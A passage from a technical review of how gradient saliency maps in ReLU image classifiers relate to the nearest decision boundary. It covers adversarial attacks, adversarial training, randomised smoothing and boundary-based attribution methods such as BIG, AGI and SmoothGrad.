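Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps on their trained networks, but they don't say how often a single step was enough. DeepFool needed few steps even though a path in these networks probably crosses many facets. This suggests that the margin often falls at about the predicted rate, at least far enough for the second step to correct the error.

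A small number of steps is weaker evidence that DeepFool has found the nearest boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the algorithm as greedy and give no guarantee that it finds the smallest change. In the one-feature network with margin 3 − ReLU(t) − 10·ReLU(−t), DeepFool goes from t = 0.1 to t = 3 in one step, although the nearest boundary is at t = −0.3. In their tests on the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool's average perturbations were 4% to 23% smaller than those from a slower method that directly minimises the size of the change together with a classification penalty. DeepFool is therefore the better search of the two, but both methods give only upper bounds on the distance to the nearest boundary.

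### Random networks and short gradient paths

According to several theorems, a gradient search quickly reaches a decision boundary in a random ReLU network. They all start from the fact that, if w has a random direction in a high dimension d, the linear function w·x is typically smaller than ‖w‖‖x‖ by a factor of about √d. The boundary w·x = 0 is therefore only about ‖x‖/√d from x. For an MNIST image with ‖x‖ = 28, this distance is about 1.

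Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, extend this to networks with several layers, each much narrower than the one before. The weights are independent Gaussians, there are no biases, and the class is the sign of a single output. For any fixed nonzero input x, with probability tending to one, the sign changes along a path that continuously follows the gradient as it changes direction. The path's length is about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

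Their proof works as follows for an input of length √d:

1. The output at the input is at most about √(log d) in absolute value.
2. Within a distance of order √(log d), only about log d of the clearly active neurons in any layer can switch off, so a fixed fraction of each layer stays on.
3. A random matrix that strongly reduces the dimension still maps onto every direction of the next layer after many of its columns have been removed. The gradient's length therefore stays above a positive constant throughout the ball.
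4. Following the gradient lowers (or raises) the output at a rate at least equal to that constant, so a path of length of order √(log d) must reach zero.

The argument requires the gradient to stay long but not to keep its direction, so the path could turn at every facet and still reach a boundary. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the initial saliency map is close to the normal of the boundary the path reaches, or that this boundary is the nearest.

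In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham also trained networks to separate even from odd MNIST digits, with the images scaled to length 28. The networks had depth 2 to 8 and 100 neurons in each hidden layer. For most of the 1,000 images tested, gradient descent changed the predicted class within a few units. This is somewhat farther than the random-network scale of 1, and consistent with the distance of 3.1 found with DeepFool.

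In 2021, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and two co-authors removed the condition on shrinking widths for two-layer networks. Bartlett and colleagues extended this to any fixed depth, provided that the width of the narrowest layer, counting the input, exceeds a certain power of the logarithm of the largest width. They prove that a single step along the initial gradient, again of order ‖x‖/√d, changes the output's sign with high probability. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) covers convolutional networks.

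A single step requires the gradient to keep its direction as well as its length. Bartlett and colleagues use the inequality

|f(x + δ) − f(x) − δ·∇f(x)| ≤ ‖δ‖ · max ‖∇f(x + v) − ∇f(x)‖, over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

The error of the linear formula after a step δ is small if the gradient changes little anywhere in the ball of radius ‖δ‖, however many facets the ball contains. To bound the change in gradient between two inputs, the proof splits it into one term per layer, each containing the neurons of that layer that are active at one input and inactive at the other. The hardest part is to bound the change at every point of the ball at once. For this, the proof uses a fine grid of points at the narrowest layer so far, because the image of the ball has the fewest dimensions there.

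### From a boundary to the nearest boundary

The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues guarantees only that one step reaches the other class, but their proof implies a stronger result. Suppose the gradient of the margin differs from w by at most ε‖w‖ everywhere in a large enough ball around x, for some ε below 1. Let r again be the linear estimate m/‖w‖. As the input moves against w, the margin falls at a rate of at least (1 − ε)‖w‖, so it reaches zero within a distance of r/(1 − ε). In any direction, the margin falls at a rate of at most (1 + ε)‖w‖, so there is no boundary closer than r/(1 + ε). The normal at the nearest boundary point is one of the gradients in the ball, or an average of several if the point is a corner, so its angle with w is at most arcsin ε.

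With ε = 0.1, for example, the nearest boundary lies between 0.91r and 1.11r away, and the saliency map is within 6 degrees of the boundary's normal. Bartlett and colleagues prove that ε tends to zero in their random networks as the widths grow. When these networks are wide, the gradient therefore points almost exactly to the nearest boundary, even though the path there leaves the home region almost immediately.

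There are good reasons to measure this in trained networks rather than assume it. The proof requires the narrowest layer to be wider than about the 240th power of the logarithm of the widest, even with one hidden layer. If the widest layer has 1,000 neurons, the narrowest would need more than about 10²⁰¹. The property may well hold at ordinary widths, as the formula for cos φ suggests, but the theorem doesn't cover any real network. Depth is another limit. Bartlett and colleagues prove that when the depth grows as a power of d, a random network's output is nearly constant and has no nearby boundary. They leave open whether trained networks stay close to linear.

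### Does the success of iterative attacks show that gradients fail?

Iterative attacks usually beat the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by an amount ε in the direction of the loss gradient's sign. Wang and colleagues infer from this that the nearest boundary segment is often outside the home region. This isn't good evidence, because FGSM is not optimal even for a linear classifier, at least as most comparisons measure it.

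The sign step is the shortest step to the boundary in ℓ∞ distance, but in Euclidean distance it is longer than the perpendicular step by a factor of √d‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This factor is about 1.25 if the weights are Gaussian, and about 3.2 if a tenth of the pixels share nearly all of the gradient equally.

The step size matters too. For FGSM, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one ε for all images, the smallest that changed the class of 90% of them, while DeepFool stops separately for each image. Even with a perfectly linear classifier, FGSM would move every image by the 90th percentile of the distances to the boundary instead of by its own distance. The 90th percentile is 2.1 times the average if the distances follow the half-normal distribution of the random networks, 1.8 times if they follow a uniform distribution, and 2.3 times if they follow an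 exponential one.

The measurements of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues make it possible to check how much of FGSM's disadvantage these effects explain. The figures are average perturbations relative to the size of the image:

| Network | Euclidean: DeepFool, FGSM | Ratio | ℓ∞: DeepFool, FGSM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20, 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.10, 0.26 | 2.6 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11, 0.39 | 3.5 | 0.04, 0.11 | 2.8 |
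| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023, 0.12 | 5.2 | 0.008, 0.024 | 3.0 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030, 0.13 | 4.3 | 0.015, 0.028 | 1.9 |

Measuring perturbations in ℓ∞, the norm FGSM uses, instead of Euclidean distance cuts the ratio of FGSM's perturbation size to DeepFool's from 3.5–5.2 to 1.9–3.0. FGSM's fixed step size could account for a factor of about 2. That leaves a factor of at most about 1.5 for everything else, including changes in the gradient along the path and the difference between following a mixture of class margins, as FGSM does, and targeting one rival class, as DeepFool does. The Euclidean ratios for the two ImageNet networks were much larger, 13 and 25, but there are no ℓ∞ figures for them.

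A footnote by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues contains better evidence for the view of Wang and colleagues. On some data sets FGSM could not change the class of every image, even with a very large ε. For a linear classifier this should not happen, because the loss would keep rising along the step until the original class lost. So for those images the gradient's prediction probably does fail somewhere along the line. (Rounding is another possible cause, since the computed gradient can be exactly zero when the network is extremely confident.)

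The nearest boundary probably still lies outside the home region in most cases, for the simpler reason that there are so many facets in between. The gradient can be a good guide to the boundary even so. In a wide random network, nearly every nearest boundary point is outside the home region, yet the gradient is nearly normal to the boundary there. A fairer test would take one step along the gradient, with its length chosen separately for each image, and compare the result with an iterative attack in the same norm. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's search along the gradient was close to such a test, and the gradient did well, though their network had smooth activations.

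### Has anyone counted?

None of the works cited here reports how often the home region of a real input contains the nearest boundary point. Croce and colleagues' count gives only a lower bound, and the "unknown" answers of Fast Geometric Projections don't measure this frequency. Wang and colleagues make the FGSM comparison but give no count.

The measurement would be easy for small networks. GeoCert finds the exact nearest boundary point for networks with up to 70 hidden neurons, so one more forward pass, at a point just short of the boundary, would show whether the activation pattern has changed. At a distance of 11% of the image's length, the random-weight formula predicts an average of 2.4 crossings for 70 neurons. If the crossings were independent, about 9% of the images would have none, and their home region would contain the nearest boundary point. For 650 neurons, the predicted share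 is almost zero. It would also be useful to record the angle between the gradient and the boundary's normal, because the saliency map could be wrong by 2 degrees or by 76 when the pattern has changed.

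## Do adversarially trained networks have gradients closer to the boundary normal?

In adversarial training, an attack alters the training images, within a fixed distance, to raise the loss as much as possible, and the network learns to classify the altered images correctly. This tends to push the decision boundary away from the original images. Networks trained this way also have saliency maps in which the object is easier to recognise. Wang and colleagues argue that this is because the gradient of a robust network lies closer to the normal of the nearest boundary.

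### What a stable gradient guarantees

Their argument starts from a limit on how fast the saliency map can change. Let g(x) be the map at x, and let x* be the nearest boundary point. Suppose that

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x′ − x‖

for every x′ within some distance δ of x, and that x* is also within δ. Proposition 3.2 of Wang and colleagues then gives

‖g(x*) − g(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x* − x‖

The proof applies the assumption at x′ = x*. It uses the vector g(x*) as the boundary's normal, which is correct if g is the gradient of the margin.

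In the example network at x = (0, 0), crossing the facet x₂ = 1, at distance 1, changes the gradient by a vector of length 4. So λ must be at least 4, and no other nearby facet requires a larger value. The nearest boundary point is 1.455 away, which gives a bound of about 5.8. The gradients at x and at that boundary point are (−1, 0) and (−1, −4), which differ by 4, so the bound holds. But the bound limits the angle between them only if it is smaller than the length of the gradient at x. That length is 1, so a bound of 5.8 allows the gradient at the boundary to point in any direction.

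The bound also gets looser as the input approaches a facet. At (0, 0.99) the same jump happens after a step of 0.01, so λ is 400 and the bound is about 198, although the true difference is still 4. Most inputs of a trained network are very close to a facet, so even tiny jumps can require a large λ. The relative change ε used earlier for random networks is a better measure because it doesn't divide by the distance to a facet.

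Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that links robust predictions to robust saliency maps, which suggests that adversarial training may make gradients more stable. Lee and colleagues are more cautious, because adversarial training aims at stable outputs and can stabilize gradients only indirectly. A linear classifier, for example, has a constant gradient even when its boundary is so close to the data that small perturbations change its predictions.

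### The measured differences

Wang and colleagues tested their claim on ResNet50 networks, using 5,000 correctly classified images from CIFAR-10 and 1,500 from a subset of ImageNet. For each image, they measured the Euclidean distance between the saliency map and the gradient at the closest boundary point their attacks could find. After adversarial training with Euclidean attacks, this distance fell from 59.96 to 1.23 on CIFAR-10 and from 8.48 to 0.41 on ImageNet.

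These large drops don't show how much the direction improved. Two vectors of length 1 can differ by at most 2, so a difference of 59.96 means the vectors were not scaled to unit length, and shorter gradients alone would reduce the difference. For instance, dividing the whole margin of the example network by 50 reduces the difference at (0, 0) from 4 to 0.08 but leaves the angle at 76 degrees.

We can roughly estimate how much of the drop shorter gradients could explain. If adversarial training left the margins unchanged and made the boundary k times as far away, the linear estimate r = m/‖w‖ implies that the gradients would be about k times shorter, and the measured difference would fall by a factor of k without any change in direction. The distances found by the attacks of Wang and colleagues give the following values of k:

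| Data and adversarial training | Difference between the two gradients | Factor by which it fell | Factor k by which the distance rose | Factor left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean, 0.5 | 1.23 | 49 | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| ImageNet, Euclidean, 3.0 | 0.41 | 21 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 1.61 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

On this estimate, shorter gradients could account for the whole drop in one of the ℓ∞ networks and most of it in the other. In the Euclidean networks, they leave a factor of 4 to 5 unexplained. Some of that factor may come from a better gradient direction, but smaller margins would also contribute, because they would make the gradients even shorter.

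The estimate is crude because it divides averages by averages and relies on the linear formula for the distance. Some of the ImageNet figures also include images for which the attacks found no boundary. Wang and colleagues define the boundary gradient as the gradient of the predicted class's logit, but the normal also depends on the rival class's logit. The angle between the two margin gradients would take the rival's logit into account and would not depend on the gradients' lengths.

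### Why adversarial training shortens the gradient

The adversarial training objective leads to shorter gradients. Suppose the margin is affine near an image, with gradient w. An attack of Euclidean size ε can then lower the margin by ε‖w‖₂, and an attack that changes every pixel by up to ε can lower it by ε‖w‖₁. Training against these attacks therefore penalises the gradient's L2 norm in the first case and its L1 norm in the second.

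Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. Their training objective penalises how much the output can change within the attack radius, which is equivalent to adversarial training for certain loss functions. They let the number of images and neurons grow while the attack radius and the weight penalty shrink at matched rates. The trained networks then approach a minimiser of the expected loss that has the smallest possible sum of its average gradient length and a measure of its weight size. For ℓ∞ attacks, gradient length is the sum of the entries' absolute values, which favours gradients with many entries near zero.

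They also measured this sum in deeper networks. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, it was significantly lower after ℓ∞ adversarial training, even when the attack radius was so small that accuracy hardly changed. ResNet50 networks on ImageNet showed the same pattern. This is direct evidence of shorter gradients, though in different networks from those Wang and colleagues studied.

Lunk and colleagues expect the penalty to make the gradient exactly zero at many data points and sparse at the others, which lie close to the boundary. A zero gradient is stable and satisfies Proposition 3.2 with a small λ as long as the input is far from any facet with a large jump. But it is a bad explanation because it has no direction, as at (2, 0) in the example network.

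The same work also gives some reason to expect better gradient directions. The penalty is closely related to the size of the decision boundary, so it favours boundaries without unnecessary bends. In a two-feature example, ordinary training produced a boundary that oscillated to fit individual data points, while adversarial training produced one with long straight pieces parallel to the axes. A straighter boundary has fewer different normals near an input, so picking the wrong segment matters less. However, the gradient at the input may still not be parallel to any of those normals.

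### Does smoothing improve the direction?

Randomised smoothing is a way to make a trained network more robust without retraining it. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class the network predicts most often. Theorem 3.3 of Wang and colleagues concerns a smoothed single-layer network, where the logit of class i is ReLU(wᵢ·x). It gives an upper bound on the difference between the gradients at two inputs of the same class, and the bound falls as the standard deviation σ of the noise rises. They conclude that smoothing brings the saliency map closer to the normal of the nearest boundary.

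The proof doesn't support this conclusion. It replaces the vote over classes with the average logit under noise, which need not favour the same class, and finds the gradient

gᵢ(x) = Φ(wᵢ·x / s)·wᵢ, with s = σ‖wᵢ‖

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The gradient is thus a positive multiple of wᵢ at every input and for every amount of noise. Smoothing can change its length but not its direction, so a bound on the difference between two such gradients is only a bound on the difference in length.

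Adding noise need not make even the gradient's length more stable. Suppose wᵢ has length 1, and wᵢ·x is 2 at the input and 1 at the boundary point. Without noise, the gradient is wᵢ at both points, so the difference is zero. With σ = 1 the difference is 0.136, and with σ = 10 it is 0.039. The upper bound falls as σ rises, but the actual difference first rises and then falls.

The saliency map also leaves out the rival class's score. With w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), the boundary between the two smoothed scores is the line x₁ = x₂, with normal (1, −1). The saliency map of class 1 points along (1, 0) for any amount of noise, so it is always 45 degrees off the normal. An earlier version by Wang and colleagues states the bound as proportional to 1/σ and assumes a minimum gradient length, but that assumption doesn't constrain the gradient's direction either.

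Smoothing can improve the gradient's direction in a network with hidden neurons, because the average gradient combines several weight vectors. In the example network, averaging the gradient over noise with σ = 1 around (0, 0) gives (−0.84, −0.63). The noise sometimes switches on the third neuron, which reduces the angle between the gradient and the normal at the nearest boundary point from 76 to 39 degrees. For ResNet50, Wang and colleagues report that smoothed gradients at the input and at the boundary become more similar as the noise increases. This could also be an effect of length, because they again measure similarity by Euclidean distance, and averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector.

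### Alignment with the image

Robust networks could have clearer saliency maps for reasons unrelated to the boundary's normal. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, suggest that the gradient becomes more similar to the image itself. They define the alignment of an image x with the gradient g as

α(x) = |x·g| / ‖g‖

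which is the length of x times the absolute cosine of the angle between x and g. For a linear classifier without a constant term, this is exactly the distance to the boundary. The boundary can then be far from an image only if the gradient resembles the image or its negative, so parts of the image should reappear in the map.

ReLU networks without biases have a similar property. Multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every logit by the same number, from which it follows that the margin equals x·w, where w is its gradient. The linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, r, is therefore equal to the alignment of x with w. Biases add a term β that is constant within each linear region, and the relation weakens to

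r ≤ α(x) + |β| / ‖w‖

Etmann and colleagues tested the idea by training 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuning ResNet50 on ImageNet at seven settings. Instead of using adversarial training, they penalized the squared length of the loss gradient and varied the strength of the penalty to get different degrees of robustness. The median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

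For individual images, alignment and r were highly correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the dot product of image and gradient was negative about as often as positive, so the rising median alignment meant that the dot products were more spread out in both directions. Alignment may therefore explain why robust networks have clearer maps on average, but on ImageNet it doesn't indicate which images are far from the boundary.

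Alignment is also a poor guide to whether the gradient is normal to the nearest boundary. Take a network without biases whose margin is x₁ − 4·ReLU(x₂). At (1, −0.1) the gradient is (1, 0), and the alignment and r are both 1, as the theory predicts. But the nearest boundary is only 0.34 away, across the facet x₂ = 0, and its normal (1, −4) is 76 degrees from the gradient. Alignment also depends on how the pixels are encoded. Shifting all pixel values, with a compensating change in the biases, changes the alignment but not the angles between gradients and normals.

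Etmann and colleagues' distance measurements are more informative about the boundary. They compared r with the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack for 1,000 validation images from each data set, and the two were highly correlated even on ImageNet. This is good evidence that the gradient and the margin together predict which images are close to a boundary in large trained networks. But the correlation could be high even if the predicted distances were inaccurate or the directions were wrong.

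They also searched for a class change along the loss gradient, choosing a separate step length for each image, which makes the comparison with iterative attacks fairer than using the fast gradient sign method. On ImageNet, the iterative attacks consistently found smaller changes than this search, so the gradient was not exactly normal to the nearest boundary. If the boundary were flat, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the normal would be the shortest distance to the boundary divided by the distance along the gradient. This ratio would give a rough estimate of the angle for each image, regardless of the gradient's length. However, the loss gradient mixes several rival classes, so it would be better to search along the gradient of a single margin.

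### Robustness away from the data

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, assume that natural images occupy only a small part of the input space, close to a curved surface called the data manifold. Changes along the manifold produce another natural image, while changes that lead away from it look like noise. Srinivas et al. split the gradient g at an image into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, g_off. The saliency map looks noisy if g_off is large.

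The size of g_off determines how sensitive the network is to noise that leads away from the manifold. For small Gaussian noise u, the output changes by about u·g, and the average of its square is σ²‖g‖². If the noise is restricted to the perpendicular directions, the average is σ²‖g_off‖². The ratio of the two is

q = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

so a network that is relatively insensitive to such noise has a gradient that lies mostly along the manifold.

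Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction equally, but Srinivas and colleagues suggest why it might still reduce q. To classify the images, the network must react to some changes along the manifold. It doesn't need to react to changes perpendicular to the manifold, so training can remove that part of the gradient without reducing accuracy. They acknowledge that this is not a rigorous proof.

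Their experiments support this. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robustness methods, including adversarial training, and used an autoencoder to estimate which directions run along the manifold. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to noise perpendicular to the manifold than to noise along it. Stronger robust training reduced sensitivity to perpendicular noise, while sensitivity to noise along the manifold stayed roughly constant. Even stronger robust training reduced both, and accuracy fell steeply.

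Srinivas and colleagues measured how natural the gradients looked by comparing them with the output of a diffusion model, which estimates the direction that makes a noisy image more probable. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. The fall is a problem for any explanation in which robustness alone makes maps clearer. Srinivas and colleagues can account for it, because in their explanation excessive training for robustness also removes the part of the gradient that the classifier needs. The explanation of Wang and colleagues would fit only if the angle between the gradient and the boundary's normal also grew in the most robust networks, and they tested too few training settings to show whether it did.

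A smaller q could also bring the gradient closer to the boundary's normal. Suppose the part along the manifold stays the same on the way to the boundary, while the perpendicular parts at the two ends have equal length but unrelated directions. The cosine of the angle between the gradients at the two ends is then 1 − q, so reducing q from 0.8 to 0.2 would reduce the angle from 78 to 37 degrees. The assumption that the part along the manifold stays the same would have to be tested by measurement, but if it holds, reducing q would both remove noise and align the gradient better with the normal.

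Another explanation concerns what the network learns. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) attributes clearer maps to the use of robust features, which are patterns in the data that small changes to the image can't reverse. This is consistent with the removal of perpendicular sensitivity but doesn't imply anything about angles. The sparsity studied by Lunk and colleagues is probably only part of the answer, because they found that adversarial training with Euclidean attacks did not make gradients sparser, while Srinivas and colleagues obtained clearer maps with such attacks.

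### Training that enlarges the linear regions

Croce and colleagues take a more direct approach, using a penalty that enlarges the linear regions around the training images so that the gradient stays constant over a greater distance. For one network trained this way on traffic signs, the gradient was guaranteed to lie along the boundary normal for nearly all test images, which is much stronger evidence than the differences measured after adversarial training. But with the same architecture on handwritten digits, the guarantee held for almost no test images.

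Lee and colleagues developed a similar method at the same time, with stable gradients as the goal rather than robust predictions. Directly maximising the distance to the nearest facet, the smallest |z|/‖∇z‖ of any hidden neuron, is difficult, since only the nearest neuron affects the result and the ratio makes optimisation unstable. They therefore add a smoother penalty to the loss, summed over the neurons:

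‖∇z‖² + C·max(0, 1 − |z|)

The first term shortens the gradient of every pre-activation, and the second, weighted by a constant C, pushes every pre-activation to at least 1 in absolute value. If both succeed, every hyperplane is far from the input. The penalty doesn't use the class labels. Most of the extra computation comes from calculating a gradient for every neuron, and sampling a few input features at each step reduces it. With three sampled features on MNIST, a training step took a little over twice as long as usual.

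They call the method ROLL and tested it on a fully connected four-layer network trained on MNIST:

| Training | Accuracy | Median distance to the nearest facet | Largest distance | Regions containing the 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0091 | 10,000 |
| ROLL, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.107 | 9,986 |
| ROLL, C = 1 | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.4345 | 8,523 |

The median distance rose by a factor of 15 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of 50 with a loss of one percentage point. Gradient length can't explain this increase, because multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by a constant scales |z| and ‖∇z‖ equally and leaves the distance, |z|/‖∇z‖, unchanged. With standard training, no two test images shared a linear region.

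Even the enlarged regions are probably too small to contain the nearest boundary for most images. Jordan and colleagues found an average distance to the boundary about 50 times the largest median in the table, though they measured it in a small MNIST network that only separated ones from sevens. But in the network with 97% accuracy, some ones and sevens share a linear region. If the network classifies them differently, the boundary must run through that region, and the gradient of the margin there is normal to that part of the boundary.

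The method also worked on larger networks, but with a much smaller effect. For an 18-layer ResNet trained on Caltech-256, a set of photographs of 256 kinds of object, computing the distance to the nearest facet took too much computation. Lee and colleagues instead searched for the largest change in the gradient of the correct class's logit when each pixel moved by at most 8/256, though the search could miss the largest one. The median change they found, summed over pixels, fell from 1,118 to 1,047, about 6%, with practically the same accuracy. The largest change among the 1,024 images tested fell by 29%.

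This measurement has the same weakness as Wang and colleagues' measurement. The penalty shortens the gradients of the hidden neurons, which may also shorten the gradient of the output. A shorter gradient changes by a smaller amount even if it turns by the same angle, so a 6% reduction could easily come from length alone. Only 40 of the 1,024 changed images were assigned to a different class, compared with 42 under standard training, so the measurement mostly describes how the gradient varies within a class, not whether it matches the boundary normal.

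## Do explanations computed at the boundary do better?

The gradient at the input can be normal to a phantom boundary. One remedy, proposed by Wang and colleagues, is to compute the explanation at the nearest boundary point, or along the line from that point to the input. Other methods average the gradient over noisy copies of the input, follow the path of an attack, or soften the activation pattern. The input (0, 0) of the example network is a hard case for all of these methods. Its saliency map is (−1, 0), but the normal at its nearest boundary point, (0.353, 1.412), is (−1, −4).

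### The gradient at the boundary point

The boundary-based saliency map is the gradient at the boundary point nearest to the input. For the input (0, 0), it is (−1, −4), which is the correct normal by construction. Neurons that switch close to the input do not affect it. For example, the plain maps at (0, 0.99) and (0, 1.01) are 76 degrees apart, while the boundary-based maps are identical.

Finding the true normal requires locating the nearest boundary point and differentiating the margin there. Wang and colleagues approximate both steps by using the closest point their attacks find and differentiating a single logit. Corners can also make the map ambiguous. For the input (0.99, 1.04), the nearest boundary point is the corner (1, 1.25), and the map is (−1, −4) or (0, −4) depending on which side of the facet the search stops.

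### Integrating from the boundary

Wang and colleagues' main proposal builds on integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. It explains the difference in score between the input x and a reference input x′, the baseline, which for images is often all black:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line from x′ to x)

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness. Any feature with the same value in the input x and the baseline x′ gets a score of zero, so a black pixel always scores zero when the baseline is black. If the baseline is (0, 0), both features of the input (0, 0) score zero, so the method gives no explanation for that input.

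Boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG) uses the nearest boundary point as the baseline. For (0, 0), the displacement from that point is (−0.353, −1.412). The derivative with respect to x₁ is −1 along the whole line. The derivative with respect to x₂ is −4 while x₂ is above 1, which covers 7/24 of the line, and 0 on the rest, so its average is −7/6. Multiplying by the displacement gives

BIG(0, 0) ≈ (0.353, 1.647)

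The two scores add up to 2, the margin at (0, 0), because the margin at the boundary is zero.

The paper that introduced BIG integrates gradients because the closest boundary segment is only one piece of the decision surface, and even a small network has many segments near an input. It describes BIG as a sum of the normals of nearby boundaries, each weighted by the length of the line inside the corresponding region. But the line ends at a single boundary point, and the gradients along it need not be normal to any real boundary. In the example, 17/24 of the line lies in the home region, where the gradient is normal to the phantom boundary. The average gradient, (−1, −1.17), is 27 degrees away from the true normal, so by this measure BIG is worse than the boundary-based saliency map.

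### Averaging over noise

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, averages the gradient over copies of the input with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The earlier example used σ = 1, but the result depends heavily on this choice:

| σ | Average gradient at (0, 0) | Angle to the true normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (−0.977, −0.091) | 71° |
| 1 | (−0.841, −0.635) | 39° |
| 2 | (−0.685, −1.234) | 15° |
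| 5 | (−0.421, −1.683) | 0° |
| 10 | (−0.231, −1.841) | 7° |

With little noise, few samples cross the facet x₂ = 1, so the map hardly changes. With a lot of noise, the average includes regions unrelated to the nearest boundary. The near-perfect result at σ = 5 is a coincidence, and nobody could choose that value without already knowing the normal.

In an early version of their work, Wang and colleagues recommended SmoothGrad for standard networks when the boundary search takes too much computation. They later cautioned that SmoothGrad may be more faithful to a smoothed version of the network than to the original, because the average gradient is exactly the gradient of the smoothed version, whose outputs are averages over the noise. The two networks can have different boundaries. On the line straight up from (0, 0), the example network changes class at x₂ = 1.5, but its smoothed version with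 σ = 1 changes at about 1.22.

### Following an attack

Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, wanted to avoid having to choose a baseline. Their method (AGI) works as follows, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024):

1. Choose a class other than the predicted one, and run an attack that moves the input towards it along the steepest path.
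2. Accumulate the gradients over the attack's steps.
3. Repeat for several randomly chosen classes and average the results.

AGI can reach a different boundary for each target class, so it comes closer than BIG to combining information from several boundaries. But it depends on the gradient at the input to find them. From (0, 0), the attack gets stuck at x₁ = 1. The accumulated scores are (1, 0), so the second feature still gets no weight.

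Wang and colleagues also object that AGI's curved paths violate symmetry, the requirement that two features with interchangeable roles get equal scores. Their example is min(x, y) at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). A path through (1, 0) gives all the credit to y, and a path through (0, 1) gives it all to x. They say that a straight line gives each feature a score of 1, but completeness requires the scores to add up to 1, so each feature should get ½.

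BIG has a similar problem even though its path is straight. Suppose the margin is min(x, y) − ½. The input (1, 1) then has two nearest boundary points, (½, 1) and (1, ½). With (½, 1) as the baseline, BIG gives x a score of ½ and y a score of 0, and with (1, ½) it does the reverse. The explanation therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of baseline. This doesn't formally break the symmetry axiom, which covers only baselines with equal values for the two features.

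### The test with bounding boxes

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on the 1,500 ImageNet images from their alignment measurements. Each image came with a bounding box, a rectangle that people had drawn around the object, and they kept only images in which the box covered less than 80% of the picture. They used four main measures, all of which are better when higher:

- **Localisation** is the overlap between the box and the set of pixels with positive scores, divided by the area of their union.
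- **Energy** is the share of all positive scores that falls inside the box.
- **Positive share** is the sum of the positive scores inside the box divided by the sum of the absolute scores there.
- **Concentration** is high when the scores inside the box lie close to their centre of mass.

The table gives the averages for a standard ResNet50, followed by those for one adversarially trained with Euclidean attacks of size 3.0:

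| Method | Localisation | Energy | Positive share | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain saliency map | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.47, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.50 | 3.92, 4.10 |
| Boundary-based saliency map | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.47, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.50 | 3.88, 4.12 |
| BIG | 0.38, 0.39 | 0.54, 0.74 | 0.87, 0.92 | 4.35, 5.03 |
| AGI | 0.33, 0.39 | 0.48, 0.64 | 0.58, 0.88 | 4.01, 4.32 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.55, 0.62 | 0.50, 0.51 | 4.06, 4.23 |
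| Integrated gradients | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.50, 0.65 | 0.51, 0.65 | 3.97, 4.37 |

Computing the gradient at the boundary instead of at the input made practically no difference in either network. For the robust network, this fits the authors' theory, because its plain gradient should already be close to the boundary's normal. For the standard network, where the change should have helped most, they conclude that using a single boundary isn't enough. BIG did best on nearly every measure, though SmoothGrad did slightly better on energy in the standard network.

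A fifth measure was the share of images in which the highlighted area overlaps the box by more than half. SmoothGrad scored best on this measure for the standard network, and BIG scored best for the robust one.

### Why BIG's scores are mostly positive

BIG's advantage in positive share follows largely from its formula. For a linear classifier with margin gradient w, the displacement from the nearest boundary point is m·w/‖w‖², so the score of feature i is

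BIGᵢ = m·wᵢ² / ‖w‖²

which is never negative. Each pixel gets a positive score whether raising its value helps or hurts the predicted class, and whether or not it belongs to the object. The plain gradient keeps its signs, and a share of 0.50 is what random signs would give. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that BIG's positive share and concentration may owe something to its reference point. Both measures also ignore everything outside the box, so a map could do well on them with most of its weight in the background.

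More positive scores can improve localisation too. Suppose the box covers half of the image and a share p of the pixels is positive, both inside and outside the box. The localisation score is then

p / (1 + p)

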